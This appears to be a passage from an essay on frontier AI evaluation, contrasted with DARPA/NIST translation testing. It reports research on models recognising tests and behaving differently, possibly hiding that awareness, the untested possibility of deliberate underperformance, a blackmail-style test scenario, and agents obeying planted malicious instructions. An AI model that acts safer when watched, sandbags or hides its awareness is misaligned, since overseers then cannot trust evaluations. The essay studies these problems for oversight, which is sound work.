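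The largest loss may be the workshop, where the common-task rules required the winner to explain its method, so a contest improved the whole field. Och had published important methods before he joined Google, but he published nothing new in his first year there, and other researchers learned of the company's advance from a talk. Today a developer can announce a record score and say almost nothing about how it trained the model. Rivals learn that the result is possible, which helps them, but they have to rediscover the method. This secrecy has some advantages for dangerous capabilities, but it also means that a safety technique that works at one company may take years to reach the others.

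Governments can still use the cheapest part of Wayne's approach, which was paying for data and scoring. DARPA drew in outside teams this way for far less than the research cost, and a public body could do the same for safety problems that the market neglects. This would work only if a good result mattered to the companies, for instance because large customers or insurers asked for it. A university team in 2005 had much to gain from coming second to Google, but a company with a successful product may prefer not to enter a contest it could lose.

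## What translation evaluators never had to face

Even if a leading company entered a government contest, its model might recognise the test and behave differently, which no translation system could do. NIST had rules against people studying the test data or correcting the output by hand, but the program translated a test article exactly as it would have translated one for an analyst. Evaluations of frontier models also differ from translation evaluations in what a test has to prove, what an evaluator can demand and how long a result stays current.

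### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. They usually measure it by showing a model the record of a conversation and asking whether it came from a test or real use. The score, known as AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025, with 1,000 records and nine frontier models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives that study's best results as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic records, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task.

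Li and colleagues, two of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested 12 newer models on 746 records. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, a large one, so size may explain part of the improvement.

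Anthropic has seen the same thing in its own safety tests, which it describes in the "system card" published with each model. Willison (2025) quotes the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that put the model in extreme situations, such as one meant to draw it into blackmail. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to show what it would do in a real situation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess another frontier model's alignment for much the same reason. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models had. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, it added that the model did not always mention when it was aware of being tested.

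An investigator with tools for reading the internal state of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, reviewed the transcripts of an automated audit of the model, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that recognising the test appeared to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of the transcripts scored that high, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It criticises the system card for not estimating how much this recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

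A reader can't correct the audit's results without that estimate. Suppose ten of 1,000 transcripts include bad behaviour, all of them among the 570 in which recognising the test had no visible influence. The audit appears to show a rate of 1%. If the model would behave badly at the same rate in the other 430 situations outside a test, the true rate is about 1.8%. If it behaved well in those 430 only because it recognised the test, the rate could be as high as 44%.

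### Doubts about the measurements

Some of the models' apparent recognition of tests is only a response to format, because benchmark questions tend to have lettered options and tidy wording. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 open-weight models. The best score on ordinary records was 0.71. It fell to 0.62 on prompts that separated format from purpose, where some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked casual. Two models that had done fairly well on the ordinary records dropped to about chance because they classified almost anything in benchmark format as a test.

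Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures researchers use for evaluation awareness, and only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated across models. A single "awareness score" therefore has weak construct validity, at least for these models. Most of them are far smaller than a frontier model, so the result does not show that Mythos 5.2 also relies on format.

The frontier measurements also have faults. Li and colleagues found that every model they asked was more inclined to judge records written by Claude models to be real use, so the mix of records could change which model appeared most aware of being tested. Asking a model directly also gives only an upper limit on how often it would recognise a test unprompted, because it may never consider the question unless asked.

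Counting how often a model mentions a test unprompted gives a lower limit on how often it recognizes one. Heidari and colleagues could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six open-weight models, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each model's best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of test questions contained no sign that it knew it was being tested, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. An evaluator who discards the transcripts that mention a test may therefore keep many in which recognizing the test affected the model's behavior.

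The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Nayan and colleagues found that 35 models complied with harmful requests 18.0% of the time on average. The rate fell to 13.2% when the models were told that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. The first drop suggests that safety tests can make models look safer than they are, but a model that behaved well only for examiners should have complied more when told that the situation was real. These models may become more careful at any hint that the answer matters.

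The choice of measure also affects the result. One model refused 16.5% of requests framed as real and 10.7% of the same requests framed as hypothetical. Its compliance rate rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%, because ambiguous answers replaced most of the lost refusals. An evaluator who counted refusals would therefore report a much larger change in safety than one who counted compliance.

### Claims that something will not happen

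Translation evaluators mostly estimated averages. If adequacy ratings have a standard deviation of one point, 300 rated sentences are enough to estimate a system's average to within about 0.11 points. Suppose the system reverses the meaning of one sentence in 200. Even if each reversal lowers a rating from 5 to 1, the average falls by only 0.02, which is too little to detect or to affect a ranking. In a safety evaluation, a failure that occurs once in 200 uses may be the only result that matters.

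Ruling out such failures takes far more trials. If a model fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
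|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. If the developer then corrects that fault, it needs 300 new trials without a failure to bring the bound back to 1%. Passing the original 300 would not be enough, because the developer has changed the model to pass them.

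The rule also assumes the trials are independent draws from the situations the model will encounter in use. Test cases often share an author, a style and a scenario, so they tend to pass or fail together. The tests Anthropic withheld for Haiku 4.5 were many variants of three scenarios. If all the variants of a scenario give the same result, the set contains only three independent trials, and a perfect score would leave an upper bound of 63%.

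Trials mislead most when they all share a feature that real use lacks. If a model passes 300 trials because each one looks like a test, the evaluator has in effect made one observation, about how the model behaves on tests, and 3,000 more trials of the same kind would add nothing. Real use also includes requests that nobody thought to try. If these make up one request in 1,000 and the model fails on half of them, it will fail about 500 times in a million uses, even if a million trials without a failure had seemed to limit the number to three.

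Evaluators can therefore learn more from a few real incidents than from many clean trials. Rozen (2026) mentions in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had just disclosed breaches of other companies' systems by their AI tools. In its system card of 1 September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour "low" rather than "very low", citing the added uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

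### Elicitation

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have a similar problem. One success proves that a model can do something, but a failure shows only that it did not do it with the instructions, tools and effort used in that test. Elicitation is the attempt to get the best performance a model is capable of. DARPA could leave this to the GALE teams, which knew their own systems and wanted the highest score they could get.

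Even a simple measurement can depend on which questions are asked. Li and colleagues found that a set of questions chosen to suit one model could lower another's measured awareness by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst of their 12 models, so they chose questions separately for each model. In a trial with four models, the scores stopped rising at about five to seven questions. A plateau like this is some evidence that the evaluators have found most of what their method can detect, though another method might find more.

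When Nayan and colleagues reworded a set of questions, the accuracy of one of Google's Gemma 2 models fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. A classifier that read the model's internal activity still separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly. The information was in the model, but the model no longer used it to answer, so an evaluator who saw only the answers would have underestimated what was there.

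A model might also deliberately perform worse than it can. Li and colleagues note that their method assumes honest answers, and that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested this assumption. Translation evaluators worried about teams that tried too hard to get a good score, but they never had to consider whether a system was underperforming on purpose.

### Safety cases

No practical number of trials can rule out a very rare failure, so a developer can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power had relied on safety cases for decades, and by 2024 researchers were proposing them for frontier models. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had added them to its procedures.

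Combining evidence can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a company wants to show that a model will not send confidential code outside its network. In 300 trials the model never attempts it, so the rate of attempts is below about 1%. A separate filter catches all of 300 staged attempts, so it misses fewer than about 1%. If the filter's misses are unrelated to which attempts the model makes, the rate of leaks is below 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the result is about 90%. Testing the whole system directly would take about 23,000 trials without a leak to reach the same bound with the same confidence.

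Translation offices relied on this principle whenever a post-editor checked the machine's output. But the multiplication is valid only if the two safeguards fail independently, and a capable model might make the attempts that the filter misses. The first 300 trials are also much weaker evidence if the model recognised them as tests. Li and colleagues argue that any safety case has to allow for this, and that developers should report how recognisable a test is along with its results.

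A safety case at least makes the developer's assumptions visible, so a reviewer can challenge the weakest one. With a bare score, the reviewer has to guess them. But the developer writes the safety case and usually holds most of the evidence, so the method depends on reviewers who can see that evidence and are free to reject the case.

### What government evaluators can demand

DARPA could make testing a condition of a contract, and under BOLT it required teams to leave a frozen copy of their system at NIST. But it could only require testing of teams it paid. Google entered NIST's 2005 test voluntarily, and the government could not have compelled it to. Neither the American nor the British government pays for the development of today's frontier models, and neither country's evaluator has found another legal way to require testing.

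The American system is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. The government tests models' cyber abilities against a classified standard. If a model meets it, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release the model to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, two roles that GALE had kept separate. The federation objects that no outsider could catch a mistake, and proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the evidence first.

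Rozen reports that when the White House completed the details of the tests in August, an official did not immediately say which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. NIST's evaluator, CAISSI, has lost much of its leadership. ABC News reports that the administration hired and fired a director within days in April, and that the next one resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters.

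CAISI has stopped publishing findings on particular systems, but it has published them before. In 2024 it and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published the results. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which found that agents built on them were much more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone could download the models. An evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to be more tactful about what it publishes.

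ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. They can also buy the same cars the public buys. A government can likewise test an AI model once it is released, but by then the public has it too, and the company can alter a model that runs on its own computers.

Britain's institute has more money and a steadier record of publication, but no more power. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will get access to a model before release, that a company will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute's assessment differs from the company's. The government also lacks the power to restrict or halt a release. Cavanaugh and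 Camilleri write that the institute's access has been under threat, although the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models in October.

The institute's published work includes the comparison of open and closed models in cyber tests. Li and colleagues also cite two 2026 papers by its researchers, one on whether models would sabotage AI safety research and the other a case study of the institute's alignment evaluations. Both papers come from work on models before release and include a check on whether the models recognised the tests.

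The British position may change. In October the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). This power would be hard to enforce in full, since American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models. A company that refused to cooperate could lose British customers, but Britain could not stop it from releasing the model elsewhere. The United States could enforce the same power much more fully, because so many of the developers are there.

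### Models that change every few months

NIST could test translation systems once a year because they improved slowly enough for each result to stay useful until the next test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced those models on 9 June. Version 5.1 followed 84 days later, on 1 September, and version 5.2 came 69 days after that, on 9 November. If the government took the full 30 days for each model, it would spend more than a third of the time between releases on one round of tests. DARPA took three months to announce its first-year decision in GALE, and Anthropic would have replaced the model being tested by then.

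Research on evaluation has the same trouble. Li and colleagues published their measurements in September 2026, the same month Claude Fable 5.1 appeared. The newest Anthropic model they measured was Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had finished its own tests of that model by February.

Once a new AI model is released, findings about what its predecessor could do remain more useful than findings about what it couldn't. If last spring's model could find a serious software flaw, its successor very probably can too, but if it couldn't, a regulator can infer little about the successor. A translation buyer who relied on an old score only risked missing an improvement, while a regulator who relies on an old finding of inability could miss a new danger.

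A product can also change between versions. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. At its release, Fable passed queries on some sensitive topics to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic said it was working to reduce how many harmless requests the safeguards caught. Someone who tested Fable 5 in June was therefore testing two models and a filter that the company intended to adjust. An evaluator has to record which combination it tested, and someone has to decide how large a change requires a new test.

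### Are these differences of degree?

There is a good argument that none of this is really new. Translation systems did not recognise tests, but they did better on clean news articles than on the text sponsors needed to read, so their scores were also a poor guide to real use. The teams outside DARPA's contracts took part voluntarily, as AI companies do now. The rule of 3/*n* is ordinary statistics and also applied to a translation buyer who wanted to be sure a system never dropped a "not", though few evaluators had enough sentences to apply it.

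The remedies look familiar too. Nayan and colleagues recommend testing each request in matched versions that differ only in how much they resemble a test, varying the wording, and sending identical prompts twice to measure the noise. Carroll used similar reasoning when he gave his raters different mixtures of the same sentences to keep one translation from influencing their judgement of another. Li and colleagues corrected for the origin of their records using a method similar to one biologists use to remove differences between batches of measurements.

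This argument is convincing for three of the four differences. More trials, better sampling and a clear statement of the bound would improve most safety claims, even if they cannot prove that a failure will never happen. Access depends on law, and a legislature could give an evaluator the powers over AI that officials already have over cars. Money and automation could speed up some testing, although trials with people will remain slow.

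A model's ability to recognize tests is harder to deal with. Subjects in other fields also know they are in an experiment, and medical researchers handle this by giving some patients a placebo that looks like the drug. This works because patients cannot easily tell the two apart and do not get better at it from one trial to the next. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but in each of the three companies' model families that Li and colleagues measured, the newest model was the best at telling a test from real use.
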